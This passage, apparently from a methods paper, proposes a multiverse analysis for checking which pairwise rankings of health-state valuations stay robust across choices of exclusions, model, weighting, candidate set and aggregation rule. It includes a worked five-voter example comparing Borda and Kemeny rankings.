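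Researchers in psychology and statistics sometimes run a multiverse analysis, in which they try every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. The following version for rankings is a proposal, not an established standard. Varying exclusions and models is common practice in health valuation, and the removal test comes from Huang and colleagues. The new part is combining these with changes to the candidates and the aggregation rule, and keeping only the pairs whose order stays the same throughout.

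1. Before looking at any ranking, list the defensible options for five choices: whose answers to exclude, which model to fit, how much weight to give each person or comparison, which candidates to include, and which aggregation rule to use.
2. Compute the ranking for every combination of these options. If there are too many, use a random selection.
3. For each pair of outcomes, count how often each one ranks higher and how often they tie.
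4. For pairs that never change order, remove random votes and then the most influential ones, and record how many it takes to reverse the pair.
5. Report the pairs that kept their order throughout, and name the choices that reversed the others.

The surviving pairs can't form a cycle, because each ranking in the list has no cycles. These pairs may leave many outcomes unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does for one person's choices.

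The five-person example, with two people ranking A–C–B and three ranking B–A–C, is small enough to work through. Take three options for exclusions: keep everyone, remove one of the two people who rank A first, or remove one of the three who rank B first. Take two sets of candidates, with and without the near-duplicate B′. Finally, use either the Borda score or the Kemeny rule. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses:

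| Pair | First outcome ahead | Second outcome ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Only the ranking of A above C holds under every change. B never falls below C, but the Kemeny rule ties them when one of B's supporters is excluded. The order of A and B depends on who is excluded, whether B′ is a candidate, and which rule the analyst uses.

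The 7 to 2 result for B over A isn't a probability that B is better, because adding another rule that resembles the Kemeny rule would increase B's lead without adding any information about the five people. The analyst can use the counts to find which choices matter, but still has to argue for one option in each of those choices.

The list of options needs limits too. With enough strange models and exclusions, almost any pair will change order at least once, so an analyst who wants to discredit a ranking can add bad options, and one who wants to defend it can list only options that hardly differ. Writing the list before seeing the results, and asking someone with a different view to add to it, would make both harder.

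Some pairs also keep their order only because the model requires it. In the English study, the researchers required moderate, severe and extreme problems each to be at least as bad as the level below, so the final model can't rank severe anxiety or depression as worse than extreme, whatever people answered. When Feng and colleagues fitted one of their models without this requirement, severe anxiety or depression came out slightly worse than extreme (0.288 against 0.283). The report should mark such pairs separately and show how they rank in at least one analysis without the requirement.
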